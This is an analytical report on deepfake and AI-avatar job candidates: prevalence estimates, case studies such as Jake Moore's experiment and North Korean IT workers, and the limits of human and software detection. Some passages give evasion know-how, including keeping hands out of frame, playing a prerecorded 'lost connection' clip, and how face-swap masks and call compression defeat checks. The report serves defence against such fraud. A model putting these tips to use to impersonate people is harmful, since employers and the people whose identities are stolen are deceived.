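Jake Moore of ESET ran his experiment with real vacancies and real interviewers. He first invented a man with an AI-generated face, a CV written by ChatGPT, social media profiles and a forged identity document. HCAMag says this took him hours. Sievers (2026), in *Beating 261 competitors*, says the preparation took four months, including building an AI agent to suggest answers during interviews.

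Moore applied for a £38,000 sales job at a large IT firm. He worried that he might be committing a crime, so he told the chief executive about the plan. The chief executive promised to keep it confidential, and the interviewers apparently didn't know. The interviewers included an IT specialist and someone from HR, with an AI specialist in the second round. HCAMag also says that neither firm ever learned of the deception, but this firm's chief executive knew about it.

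After the first offer, a colleague challenged Moore to do it again as a woman. This took another four months, according to Sievers, because Moore had to change his voice, hair and build as well as his face. Making the female voice sound natural took a great deal of work. The new persona, Jackie Morris, had an Instagram account with pictures of her on a beach with a dog and her husband, Moore's first invented candidate.

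Jackie applied for a fixed-term marketing job that paid £30,000. According to HCAMag, she first had to talk to the company's AI chatbot and then to a human interviewer on video. Sievers describes further rounds with an IT expert and future colleagues. The AI agent displayed three possible answers to each question, and Moore chose what to say.

He also planned around the software's weaknesses. Hands caused particular trouble, so he kept his still and out of the picture. He was prepared to lower the camera's resolution, and he had recorded a blurred clip of himself appearing to lose his connection, which he could play if the deepfake failed.

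The second employer knew nothing about the experiment. Both employers made their offers after online interviews, without meeting the candidate in person. Neither account mentions a call to a former employer or an independent check of the forged identity document. Sievers reports that both personas claimed to have taught for 14 years, so a call to a school might have exposed them. Moore turned down both offers, so he never faced any checks the employers might have made before his first day.

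Jackie beat 261 other applicants, but only three of them reached the interview stage. Her CV had put her ahead of the other 258 before anyone judged her face or voice. The deepfake didn't prevent an offer, even though the interviewers had a chance to watch her closely. However, Moore didn't repeat the test with the same CV and answers and his own face, so it is unclear how much the deepfake contributed to the offer.

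The reported cost is also incomplete. HCAMag says that Moore paid $50 for the voice software and that his first face-swapping tool was free. Sievers also mentions a very powerful graphics card. The preparation took someone with long experience of cybercrime months. A beginner could copy the basic face swap more easily than the whole performance.

### Candidates run entirely by AI

Moore's personas had a person behind them, but Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the American AI evaluation platform Arena, says his company has interviewed candidates with no real person behind them. On the podcast 20VC, he said that fake candidates had passed all of Arena's technical interviews and turned out not to exist when the company tried to hire them. Even Arena's engineers had believed they were speaking to real people.

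StartupCafe.ro, which relays Business Insider's report, quotes Angelopoulos as saying that one such candidate was AI. He did not explain how Arena had worked this out, and the company gave Business Insider no details that would let anyone check. The candidates may have been avatars controlled by AI, people who had changed their face and voice, or people who used AI only to get answers.

Good technical answers don't show who or what is behind the face on screen. The Pragmatic Engineer describes another Vidoc candidate, who seemed to be hiding behind an AI filter, as an experienced and very capable engineer. A less capable person could have answered well with a chatbot's help. *Job hunters are using AI to cheat in interviews*, in The Straits Times, reports Gartner data from the end of 2025 in which 13% of applicants admitted using chatbots during interviews. A candidate's disappearance doesn't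 prove much either, since a human fraudster may also leave when an employer asks for documents.

Avatars have nevertheless made Arena's claim more plausible. An avatar system generates the whole picture, so unlike a face swap, it doesn't need a real person at the webcam. Tavus, which sells such systems, says one of them produces video 134 milliseconds after receiving the matching audio. On 1 October 2026 the company introduced Griffin, which can watch, listen, speak and gesture at the same time.

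Griffin generates the face, arms, fingers and background from a single reference picture, according to Hindustan Times' *US startup's AI avatar passes for human in job interview test*. In one demonstration, it plays Simon Says. Asking a candidate to raise a hand might be less likely to expose Griffin than to expose a face swap, because Griffin generates the hand and face together.

Tavus tested the avatar Griffin on 54 people in a simulated job interview. After a one-minute call, 48% believed they had spoken to a real person. They were 79% confident on average, and those who recognised the avatar were 81% confident. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 61%. Mint's *Can you tell if your interviewer is AI?* rightly cautions that the result doesn't show Griffin would pass in every situation.

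The test also differed from Arena's interviews because Griffin played the interviewer. Employers already use avatars in that role. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Taking Over This Crucial Part of the Recruiting Process* describes a job applicant who expected a human and met an avatar that he found "very realistic". Playing the candidate is harder in some ways, because a candidate must explain their past work and keep their story consistent through follow-up questions, usually for much longer than a minute.

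The avatars that Lana Kersanava met in Sydney are a closer comparison. The Next Web reports that the video looked convincing, but the answers were always polished, and she ended the interview after about five minutes. Her experience suggests that current avatars don't fool attentive people, but she could count only the ones she noticed, so it can't show how many go undetected. Each of those avatars also represented a real applicant. An AI system could plausibly pass a short first interview by itself, but Arena has not shown that one passed its technical interviews without a person involved.

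## How common fake candidates and deepfake interviews are

There is no reliable figure for the share of job candidates who are fake. Security companies publish what they find in their own hiring or among their customers, and surveys rely on recruiters' memories. The results are hard to compare because some count applications, while others count people, identities or employers. For example, a real American named Michael Brown learned from a labour department that someone had worked in his name at nine companies in seven states, according to The Insider's *WSJ*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation from August 2026. The journalists found two more companies, but the number of workers who used his identity is unknown.

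### Pindrop's applicants

The most quoted figures come from Pindrop, an American company of about 300 people that sells voice security and deepfake detection. *Why Your Hiring Process is Now a Cybersecurity Vulnerability* (Shahbuddin, 2025) reports that one in six applicants to the company's own fully remote jobs showed signs of fraud, and 1 in 343 had links to North Korea. One in four of the applicants with such links used a deepfake in a live interview, which works out to about 1 in 1,370 of all applicants.

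That last number is based on very few people. *Job applicants are using deepfake AI to trick recruiters* (Morse, 2025) reports that Pindrop advertised for a senior developer in early 2025 and received 827 applications. When the company interviewed one applicant, "Ivan X", in February, its software flagged a face swap. His internet address matched one that investigators already associated with North Korea. In April the company advertised another engineering job, got 541 applications in five days and checked every résumé by hand for warning signs, such as shell companies or new LinkedIn profiles with few connections. It flagged 101 applicants, or nearly 19%. It then moved many of the other 440 forward in the hiring process and found three with internet addresses linked to North Korea. One of them, "Shamar", used a face swap in his interview.

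The two jobs drew 1,368 applicants in total, so Ivan and the other three would make 1 in 342, almost exactly the published ratio. The other ratios fit less well. Ivan and Shamar both used face swaps, which would be two in four. The flagged share would be about 20%, but Pindrop's chief executive, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, gave 16.8% in *1 in 343 job applicants is now a fake from North Korea* (Brady, 2025). Pindrop may have used a larger group of applicants that it hasn't described. Even so, Shahbuddin describes only two people who used deepfakes, and two cases among 1,368 applicants are consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 5,600 to 1 in 190.

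The count could also be too low. Software can catch a face swap only during a call, and Pindrop apparently didn't interview the 101 people it had already flagged. The ratio leaves out deepfake users without North Korean links. However, Shamar's link to North Korea rests on an address from Astrill, a commercial service that hides a user's location. North Korean workers often use it, but other people can use it too.

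The "1 in 6" figure depends heavily on what Pindrop treats as a sign of fraud. In April 2025 Morse reported that about 100 of the first 827 applicants, or 12.5%, had used fake identities. By June, after Pindrop drew up its list of warning signs, the share for the same 827 people rose to slightly over 20%. Some of those counted as fake may have been honest applicants who rarely use LinkedIn.

Most of the suspicious applicants had no known connection to North Korea. By Pindrop's ratios, about 57 applicants showed signs of fraud for each one linked to North Korea. Balasubramaniyan told Brady that the biggest motive is money and described professional interviewers in Pakistan, India and elsewhere who stand in for people who just want a job. Shahbuddin and Halbert (2026) write in *Extending GitLab's Findings* that AI-generated media makes up only a small share of impersonation and that most confirmed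 cases are found through other signals. This carries some weight because Pindrop built its product to detect deepfakes, although it now also sells checks for the other signals.

Balasubramaniyan thinks that if Pindrop is getting fake applicants, everyone is. That may be true for similar remote jobs, but he estimates that a fully remote job attracts more than 800 applicants and an in-person job about 100, so the two probably draw different people. Pindrop's newer data will be even less typical, because he told IT Brew in January 2026, for *Why HR and cybersecurity need to collab on spotting fake IT workers*, that half of his recruiting team was "actively trying to interview fake candidates".

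### Amazon's blocked applicants

Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean operatives from joining since April 2024. The Insider reported that the total had passed 2,900 by August 2026.

It isn't clear what Amazon counted. Schmidt wrote of operatives, but Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon* refers to profiles, and The Independent's *Amazon says over 1,800 North Koreans blocked from applying for jobs* refers to job applications. Operatives in the Nisos cell sent thousands of applications each, so 1,800 applications could in principle come from one person. The count also can't be turned into a rate without the total number of Amazon applicants.

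Amazon's AI model screens for connections to nearly 200 high-risk institutions, anomalies in applications and locations that don't match, and people then check the results. Schmidt said attempts had grown by 27% a quarter in 2025, which would compound to about 160% over a full year. Some of that growth could come from better detection. Amazon says it has never hired such a worker directly, but the Wall Street Journal's reporters found evidence that North Koreans had worked for an Amazon contractor under Michael Brown's name.

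### Why surveys of recruiters give such high numbers

The highest survey figure comes from HYPR, which sells identity verification and presents the survey in *Hiring Fraud Is Everywhere. Discovery Is Still an Accident* (2026). IT Brew reports that 98% of the 500 American HR staff HYPR surveyed had experienced candidate fraud.

Someone who has met one fake candidate in ten years counts the same in the 98% figure as someone who meets one every week, so the figure does not mean that 98% of candidates, or even 1%, are fraudulent. If a share *p* of candidates are fake and a recruiter has dealt with *n* candidates, the chance of having met at least one fake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1% of candidates are fake, a recruiter who has dealt with 400 candidates has a 98% chance of having met at least one fake.

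The size of the employer therefore affects the answer. In a survey by HireRight, a background-checking company, only 7% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees had found no discrepancies in candidates' details in the past year, according to Business Wire. Among small and medium-sized businesses it was 41%. Large employers check far more people, so they would find more discrepancies even if their candidates were equally honest. (A discrepancy can be as minor as a wrong date.)

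The wording of the question also affects the result. The Hackett Group's *2026 Candidate Fraud Quick Poll Results* (2026) found that 67% of recruiters had encountered suspected candidate fraud in the previous 12 months. HireRight asked more narrowly about identity fraud, and one in six organisations had encountered it, while another 30% were unsure, according to TechIntelPro's *HireRight 2025 Report* (2025). GetReal Security, which sells deepfake detection, asked security and fraud leaders whether their company had hired a fraudulent candidate, and Security Magazine reports that 41% said yes. The share of companies that hired a fraudulent candidate should not exceed the share that encountered one, so the surveys must differ in whom they asked or how they defined fraud.

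Two surveys asked specifically about deepfakes. Resume Genius, which makes résumé-writing software, found in June 2026 that 17% of American hiring managers had caught candidates using deepfakes in video interviews. Software Finder found that 15% of hiring professionals had seen face swapping, according to Biometric Update. The formula can turn the 17% into a rough rate, but the result depends on how many people each manager has interviewed, a number Resume Genius didn't publish.

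| Video interviews per manager | Share of deepfakes that would produce 17% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9%, or about 1 in 110 |
| 100 | 0.19%, or about 1 in 540 |
| 500 | 0.04%, or about 1 in 2,700 |

Managers probably miss some deepfakes and mistake some honest candidates for deepfakes, so these rates may be inaccurate. CPA Practice Advisor's *Survey* describes a Greenhouse survey in which 36% of American job seekers had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in video interviews. Of these, 59% wanted to look more professional and 37% wanted to hide physical or identity traits. An artificial background can blur the edges of a real face, and an interviewer may mistake the blur for a face swap.

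Resume Genius had also reported 17% in March 2025. Two surveys can't establish a trend, and the company gives two different sizes for its 2026 sample, 1,500 people and 1,000. But if managers had begun to see far more deepfakes in those 15 months, the figure should have risen. It wouldn't include deepfakes that have become good enough to go unnoticed.

In the second quarter of 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 3,000 job candidates rather than recruiters, and 6% admitted that they had posed as someone else in an interview or had someone else pose as them. Others will have done this without admitting it. The figure covers every kind of impersonation, so the share who used a deepfake is probably much smaller.

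### Gartner's "one in four"

Gartner predicts that by 2028 "one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake". Articles about hiring fraud often cite this as one in four candidates. One person can maintain dozens of profiles, so a quarter of all profiles could be fake even if the people behind them were a tiny share of job seekers.

Reporting soon dropped the distinction between fake candidates and candidates faked with AI. Ascott (2025), in *AI Deepfake Scammers Infiltrating The Hiring Processes At Alarming Rates, Gartner Reports*, wrote of "job candidates" who would be fake "due to AI manipulation". Gartner's sentence does not mention AI, and a profile with a stolen name and an ordinary photograph would presumably count as fake under it.

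Gartner gave no method for the forecast. It probably wasn't based on the survey that produced the 6% result, although Gartner's July 2025 announcement puts the forecast right after that result. Ascott's article appeared on 9 April, just over a week into the quarter in which Gartner ran the survey. The forecast may turn out to be right, but it isn't evidence of how many candidates are fake now.

### Counting North Korean workers

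Investigators' figures are more reliable because they are based on people who got the job. CrowdStrike investigated more than 320 cases between July 2024 and June 2025 in which North Koreans had obtained work as remote software developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *CrowdStrike report details scale of North Korea's use of AI*. IT Brew cites CrowdStrike data showing a 220% rise in 12 months in the number of companies that had hired such workers. If both figures refer to the same period, there were about 100 cases the year before. CrowdStrike sees only the companies that call it in, so growing awareness may account for part of the rise. ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up* reports that Huntress documented at least five cases in 2026 in which workers linked to one North Korean group were hired.

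Hylender, Langlois, Pinto and colleagues (2026) estimated the total number of workers in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from the American telecoms company Verizon. They put the number of possible stolen identities at 15,000 and assumed that a typical worker uses three to five at a time, which gives 3,000 to 5,000 workers. They describe the result as "in the low thousands" and warn of considerable uncertainty.

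The division overstates the number of people working at any one time if the 15,000 identities built up over several years, because workers abandon identities and take up new ones. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed number of identities per worker. Shahbuddin and Halbert relay a finding by the software company GitLab that one North Korean worker had 21 personas. If everyone had that many, 15,000 identities would represent only about 700 workers. Undiscovered identities would raise the estimate.

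The Wall Street Journal's documentary gives a separate estimate of 1,600 to 3,000 workers in 2025, most of them in China. It also puts the scheme's income at about $800 million a year, or $267,000 to $500,000 per worker. That looks high, since US agencies say some individuals earn up to $300,000. The United Nations' estimate of $250 million to $600 million, which Shahbuddin cites, fits Verizon's 3,000 to 5,000 workers better, at $50,000 to $200,000 each. A few thousand workers is therefore a reasonable estimate, though the sources may rely on some of the same information.

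The number of jobs could be larger. The small team in the Wall Street Journal's investigation applied to more than 1,000 companies in just over three months and got at least nine jobs in the United States and Britain. None of these totals measures how many workers used a deepfake to get hired.

### What Verizon's 12% measures

The 12% figure for internal actors in the July 2026 coverage comes from the same Verizon report, but the 22,000 cases behind it are confirmed breaches, not all recorded incidents. Verizon recorded 31,861 incidents, meaning events that compromised information or access to it. Of these, 22,625 were confirmed breaches, in which data was disclosed to an unauthorised party. Internal actors played a part in 12% of the breaches, down from 18% a year earlier.

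Many of those insiders were honest employees who made mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong person. Privilege misuse, a narrower category, accounts for 3% of breaches. Neither percentage measures how common fake employees are. Hylender and colleagues found that the vast majority of the North Korean activity they reviewed aimed to raise money through salaries, and a worker who collects a salary without leaking anything may never appear in a count of breaches.

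### Why many cases stay hidden

Hylender and colleagues point out that companies do not have to disclose publicly that they have hired a North Korean IT worker. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, since the news could embarrass them in front of customers, and ITPro lists exposure to sanctions among the risks for employers.

Some companies don't know they have hired a fake employee. In HYPR's survey, about 42% of hiring fraud was discovered only after the person had started work, and that figure excludes fraud that nobody discovered. Experts told Verizon's team that some of these workers had been among their employers' best new recruits, which gives managers little reason to investigate.

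Recruiters also reject candidates who seem suspicious without finding out who they are, and some of them are real. In a 2026 Greenhouse survey, 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland believed they had rejected real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated, according to TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*. Estimates based on suspicion can therefore be too high, even though they miss the impostors who succeed.

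The known deepfake interviews are also an unrepresentative sample. Many took place at security companies, which benefit from talking about them and so have more reason to disclose them than ordinary employers do. For example, Mitek Systems, which sells identity verification, told IT Brew about a deepfake candidate who got past its first round of interviews in 2026.

### What range the evidence supports

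A reasonable estimate is that between a few per cent and about 20% of applicants for fully remote technical jobs commit some kind of identity fraud. The upper end is based on the share of applicants that Pindrop flagged, and the lower end allows for the possibility that many of them were honest. Gartner's 6% falls within this range, although its survey covered candidates in general. The share can be far higher for a single job advertisement. One startup founder told Fortune that about 95% of the résumés he received came from North Koreans posing as Americans. The share is probably much lower for in-person jobs, but nobody has published a good estimate.

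Live deepfakes are much rarer. They are best measured as a share of interviews, because most applicants never appear on camera. Greenhouse's chief executive says only five in 100 applications lead to an interview. If Pindrop interviewed 5% of its first 827 applicants, it spoke to about 41 people, and Ivan alone would put the rate at about 1 in 41. For the second job, Shamar was one of up to 440 people interviewed. Rates from about 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 110 could produce Resume Genius's 17% figure.

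These figures suggest that candidates use live deepfakes in somewhere between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 50 video interviews for remote technical jobs, and that the rate is more likely below 1 in 100 than above it. This is a rough judgement from a handful of cases and some doubtful recollections, neither of which includes deepfakes that nobody detected. If the true rate is near the lower end, even a fairly accurate detector will flag many more honest candidates than fake ones.

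## Spotting a deepfake during the interview

Few employers seem to use detection software, so in most interviews only the interviewer can notice a deepfake. Researchers have measured how well people do this by asking them to tell real recordings from fake ones.

### How well people do without help

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, showed face-swap videos of strangers to about 1,900 people. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people each judged two real and two fake videos with sound. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed muted five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. Some of the fakes in *DF26* were face swaps and animated faces from existing collections, and others were new videos AI had generated from scratch.

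In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested 300 listeners on commercial voice clones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) covers 1,768 listeners and 138 kinds of synthetic speech.

| Study | Material | Fakes recognised | Real recordings recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Face-swap videos | 50% | 75% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Videos with sound | 72% | 79% |
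| Shykula and colleagues | Older face swaps and animated faces | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Fully generated videos | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* | Synthetic voices | 71.2% | 64.1% |

People missed between a quarter and a half of the fakes. They also mistook between 21% and 36% of the genuine recordings for fakes, which matters more in hiring because nearly all candidates are genuine.

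Shykula and colleagues' volunteers recognised 69% of the clips made with FaceFusion, a free face-swapping program, but only 43% of those made with InSwapper. FaceFusion can run a version of InSwapper, so the gap may have more to do with the clips than with the software, and the InSwapper figure is based on only 46 answers. The volunteers did worst on clips from one of the new video generators, which they called fake only 25% of the time. They called real clips fake 24% of the time, so they were probably guessing.

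Practice improves detection a little. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 participants judged a set of videos, learned which answers were wrong and then judged again. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. Their confidence was about 12 points higher than their accuracy, so an interviewer who feels sure may still be wrong.

People seem to have become more suspicious of voices without getting better at recognising fake ones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* reports that the share of fake voices listeners recognised barely changed between 2021 and 2026, while the share of real voices they recognised fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Fake voices from commercial services were the hardest to recognise, with listeners identifying 61.3% of them. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, a small study by Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), 47 listeners did worse than chance at marking fully synthetic speech. But they rated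 its quality differently from that of real speech, so they may have heard a difference without recognising it as a sign of AI.

None of these studies tested recruiters during a live call. An interviewer has much longer than five seconds and can ask questions, and Barrington and colleagues found that longer and unscripted recordings were easier to judge. But the participants knew they were looking for fakes, and about half of what they saw or heard was fake. An interviewer usually has no reason to expect a deepfake and also has to assess the candidate's answers.

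### What gave known candidates away

At Pindrop, the first clues were strange noises and odd changes of tone in remote interviews, which recruiters reported to the chief executive, according to Morse. In February 2025 Katelyn Halbert, the company's market intelligence manager, interviewed someone whose answers were vague and came a few seconds late. When she saw that the lips didn't match the words, she went to the head of HR and the vice-president of research, IT Brew reports. This may have been the candidate called Ivan X, whom Pindrop's software flagged the same month.

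Dawid Moczadło of Vidoc found clues in candidates' answers as well as visual faults. He told Morse about a deepfake candidate who listed several well-known organisations on his résumé but couldn't give any details about them. CNews' Russian article *Дипфейк проходит собеседование* ("A deepfake passes the interview", 2026) describes what appears to be the same company's experience with two fake candidates. The interviewers came to suspect that one man was behind both. The second candidate was much more confident in the technical interview, probably because he had already heard the questions while posing as the first.

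Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security noticed several warning signs before he was sure that a job candidate was a deepfake. ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026), which summarises a report in The Register, says the candidate first tried to keep his camera off. His face then looked smooth and plastic, and the reflection in his glasses suggested a green screen. He repeated questions before answering them, and his answers closely followed Rebholz's public posts. Rebholz had researched deepfakes for years, but he hesitated because he feared rejecting a real person. Detection software later confirmed that the video was fake.

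Many of these signs have innocent explanations. A bad connection can delay answers and put lips out of sync with sound, and nervous candidates repeat questions. Repeating a question can also give a chatbot time to answer, but candidates showing their real faces can use chatbots too. The combination of signs persuaded Rebholz, but he still needed software to be sure.

A company can avoid hiring a fake candidate without detecting the deepfake. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) reports a case in Tokyo in which an applicant used AI to impersonate a real executive in an interview with a Japanese IT company. He asked for fully remote work and ended the call when the company told him he would have to attend in person. Analysts found signs of a synthetic recording only afterwards.

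### Asking the candidate to move

Interviewers have recently started to ask candidates for movements that may disrupt a face swap. The telecoms company Somos requires candidates to wave a hand in front of their face, and other employers ask them to turn off virtual backgrounds and pan the camera around the room, according to Entrepreneur's *Hiring Managers Are Going to Extremes to Weed Out Fake AI Applicants*. Some interviewers ask candidates to hold up three fingers, according to The Irish Times.

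The advice to have candidates turn sideways dates back to at least 2022, when ZDNET's *How to spot a deepfake?* described experiments in which most live deepfakes failed obviously once the head turned a full 90 degrees. The software had to invent much of the profile because its training data contained few good side views. The experimenter expected this shortage to last because ordinary people rarely publish pictures of themselves in profile.

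Asking a candidate to put a hand in front of their face tests whether deepfake software can draw the false face around it. In March 2026 IBTimes UK's *What Is The Three-Finger Test?* described a video call in which Jim Browning, who investigates scammers by posing as a victim, asked a suspected fraudster to hold up three fingers. The fingers warped and the false face slid out of place. In April, John's *Worried you're talking to an AI deepfake?* quoted two warnings against relying on the test. Ben Colman, who runs Reality Defender, said it had worked well a couple of years earlier but the software was adapting. Manny Ahmed of the company OpenOrigins said it gives people "false confidence". Colman sells an alternative to such tests, but newer measurements support his claim.

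*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different movements expose live face swaps. Six volunteers each recorded six sessions with their own face and twelve with a face swapped using the open-source programs DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. In each session, they sat still for two seconds, then performed five to nine actions in random order, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye, while a deepfake detector scored the video.

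Firc and colleagues measured the detector's performance by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine recording. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The detector's AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers sat still and 0.988 when averaged over all the movements in a session, though it varied between movements.

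| Action | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two demands at once, such as covering the mouth while turning | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Turning the head seems to make both programs easier to detect. Covering the face made FaceFusion harder to detect, the only change from sitting still that was clearly larger than chance variation. The likely explanation is FaceFusion's optional mask, which recognises objects in front of the face and leaves them out of the swap, so the hand on screen is the real hand. The mask was on throughout the test, but there was no comparison with it off. If the mask is the cause, an interviewer who relies on a hand wave is using a movement that FaceFusion is designed to handle.

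The fakes were also slower. Volunteers typically took 3.1 seconds to complete an action when showing their own face, 4.0 with DeepFaceLive and 3.6 with FaceFusion. The delay was most revealing when they covered their face, which partly made up for the weaker visual evidence. A computer can measure a half-second delay, but an interviewer could hardly tell it from hesitation or a slow connection.

These numbers come from a detector that analysed people's movements, so they don't show what an interviewer would notice, and six people from one broad ethnic group can't represent all candidates. The complete system, which also required volunteers to finish every action in time, let through 2 of the 72 fake sessions. It also rejected 4 of the 36 genuine ones, and an employer that turned away 11% of its honest candidates would soon stop using it.

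Some candidates avoid the test. The candidate Attack of the Fanboy describes held his hand beside his face. Indulgexpress' *Recruiter uses the John Cena test to catch a deepfake candidate* reports that a candidate at the digital studio Make left the call as soon as a recruiter asked for a wave. The article points out that avoiding an odd request doesn't prove anything. An honest candidate may find it insulting or not understand what the interviewer wants. Nobody seems to have measured how often honest candidates refuse, so it's unknown how strongly a refusal suggests a deepfake.

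*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed two safeguards for tests of this kind. The first checks that the person performed the task, which would catch someone who only held a hand beside their face. The second compares the caller's identity before and during the task, in case the caller briefly switches the deepfake off. Both were proposed for voice calls, but an interviewer can apply them on video by insisting on the exact movement and watching the face throughout. Jake Moore could still have used his recorded clip of a failing connection as an excuse to leave.

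Experts cited by ThaiCERT also suggest asking candidates to handle an object in the room. This works against a face swap mainly if the object passes in front of the face, because the rest of the picture is usually real. Holding the object at chest height is a better test of an avatar, because software has to generate the hand, the object and the contact between them. If the candidate couldn't have prepared for the request, it also rules out a prerecorded video. But Tavus's Griffin already generates hands, so this test may stop working too.

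A candidate who passes several unpredictable tests is less likely to be using an ordinary face swap. A well-equipped attacker may still pass, and an impostor who shows their own face will too.

### Asking about the claimed home town

Tim Rawlins of the security company NCC Group recommends asking about the place where a candidate says they live. He told IT Brew that an interviewer might bring up the local football team, a railway station or a nearby park. These questions test the candidate's story, so they can expose an impostor even if their face and voice are real. Moczadło's questions about former employers tested the candidate's work history in the same way.

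Questions about where a candidate lives work best when they follow from what the candidate has just said. Anyone can look up the nearest station in advance, and a chatbot listening to the call can supply the name in seconds. It is harder to describe the route from home to that station, or what has changed in the neighbourhood, and to stay consistent when the interviewer returns to the subject later. But a chatbot can invent these details too, and an interviewer who doesn't know the town can't check them during the call.

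Honest candidates can also fail questions about where they live. Someone who moved a month ago may not know the local park, and many people can't name a football team. A wrong answer is therefore a reason to check the candidate's address. Halbert said that judging candidates on such things doesn't feel natural to most people in HR, who learn to give applicants the benefit of the doubt.

IT Brew also mentions a tactic that TechCrunch reported for exposing North Koreans, asking the candidate to insult North Korea's leader. A refusal may indicate who the candidate fears, but not whether the face is real. Honest candidates may also decline a political question at a job interview.

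### What detection software measures

Software can look for traces that people can't see. A detector may search the image for seams around the face, unnatural skin texture or fine patterns left by image generators. Some detectors compare successive frames to find flicker, and some look for physical signals such as the tiny changes in skin colour with each heartbeat. Clarity, a detection company that the HR platform Deel bought in August 2026, told The Irish Times that its software examines facial movements, lip-syncing, eye motions and voice patterns. Timing can also help, as in Firc and colleagues' test.

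Most detectors learn these traces from examples. Developers train a neural network on many real and fake recordings until it gives the fakes higher scores. The trained network typically gives each frame a score between 0 and 1. Shykula and colleagues averaged the scores of 32 evenly spaced frames to score a whole clip. A high score means the clip resembles the fakes in the training data. The chance that a candidate is fake also depends on how common fake candidates are, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance.

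Someone then has to choose the score above which the software flags a candidate. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more honest people. To get a false positive rate of 1%, an employer could run the detector on recordings of people it knows are genuine and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of the recordings exceed. The recordings need to match the employer's own calls in their mix of cameras, connections and people. Firc and colleagues set their thresholds using recordings of one person, which may help explain why the system rejected so many genuine sessions.

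Many buyers keep the standard threshold of 0.5, which can miss most deepfakes. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested commercial detectors on political deepfakes from social media in September 2025. Of the three video detectors, Hive Moderation's had the highest AUC, 0.78, but the lowest accuracy, 45%. At the standard threshold, it accepted about two thirds of the fakes as real. (The paper's text describes these errors as real videos labeled fake, but its reported totals only add up if they were fakes labeled real.) Hive's scores separated real from fake fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more fakes. But an employer rarely learns which past candidates were fake, so it has little data for choosing a better threshold.

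### Why accuracy falls on real calls

A video call removes much of the evidence before the video reaches the detector. To save bandwidth, call software compresses the picture and discards fine detail that viewers won't miss. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) explains that strong compression with H.264, a common video standard, destroys the fine residue that many detectors rely on. In *SynthForensics* (2026), heavy compression reversed the ranking of detectors, because those that did best on clean video depended most on the details that compression removed. A detector that does best on clean files could therefore be a poor choice for calls.

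Phone and internet calls also distort the traces that voice detectors rely on, because they narrow the range of frequencies and fill gaps where data has gone missing. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested newer compression methods, which use a neural network to rebuild the speech at the other end. Accuracy fell sharply, even for otherwise robust detectors. The rebuilding leaves artificial traces in genuine speech, and detectors trained to use such traces as evidence of a fake did worst. They could therefore flag an honest candidate as fake.

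Detectors may also miss fakes from new generators, because these can leave traces that were missing from the training data. Shykula and colleagues tested nine research detectors trained on a 2019 collection of face manipulations. Their AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on a more recent collection of similar fakes, but only from 0.44 to 0.70 on videos that the newest AI systems had generated from scratch. Retraining the best detector on the output of one new generator raised its AUC to at least 0.93 on videos from three commercial generators that weren't in its training data. Retraining it on a different generator's output hardly helped on average, and using a third generator's output made it worse. Detectors therefore need regular updates, but an update doesn't guarantee an improvement.

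People and software also make different mistakes. The generator whose clips fooled people most often was one of the easier ones for several of the detectors. But on older face swaps, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that people were more accurate than an algorithm, at 63% against 49%. The algorithm caught 83% of the fakes but also called 86% of the real videos fake.

Until recently, hardly anyone tested detectors under interview conditions. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 and found none that was mainly about real-time video. None of the 13 best-known benchmarks covered it either. The keyword search found few papers from security conferences, so it may have missed some relevant ones, but the imbalance is large. Firc and colleagues' later study helps to fill this gap. Their detector did well without training on either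 face-swap program, but the pictures came from a good webcam in daylight.

### Independent tests and vendors' claims

*Fit for Purpose?* reports that several detection companies advertise accuracy above 98% or 99%, but four of the commercial tools it tested scored below 65%. The best commercial tool on images, Reality Defender's, reached 93.5%. The three video tools scored between 45% and 77%, and labeling every video fake would have been more accurate than any of them because most of the test videos were fake. The test used political clips that had circulated on social media. A product designed for job interviews might do better on a call, but a buyer should ask the vendor for evidence that it does.

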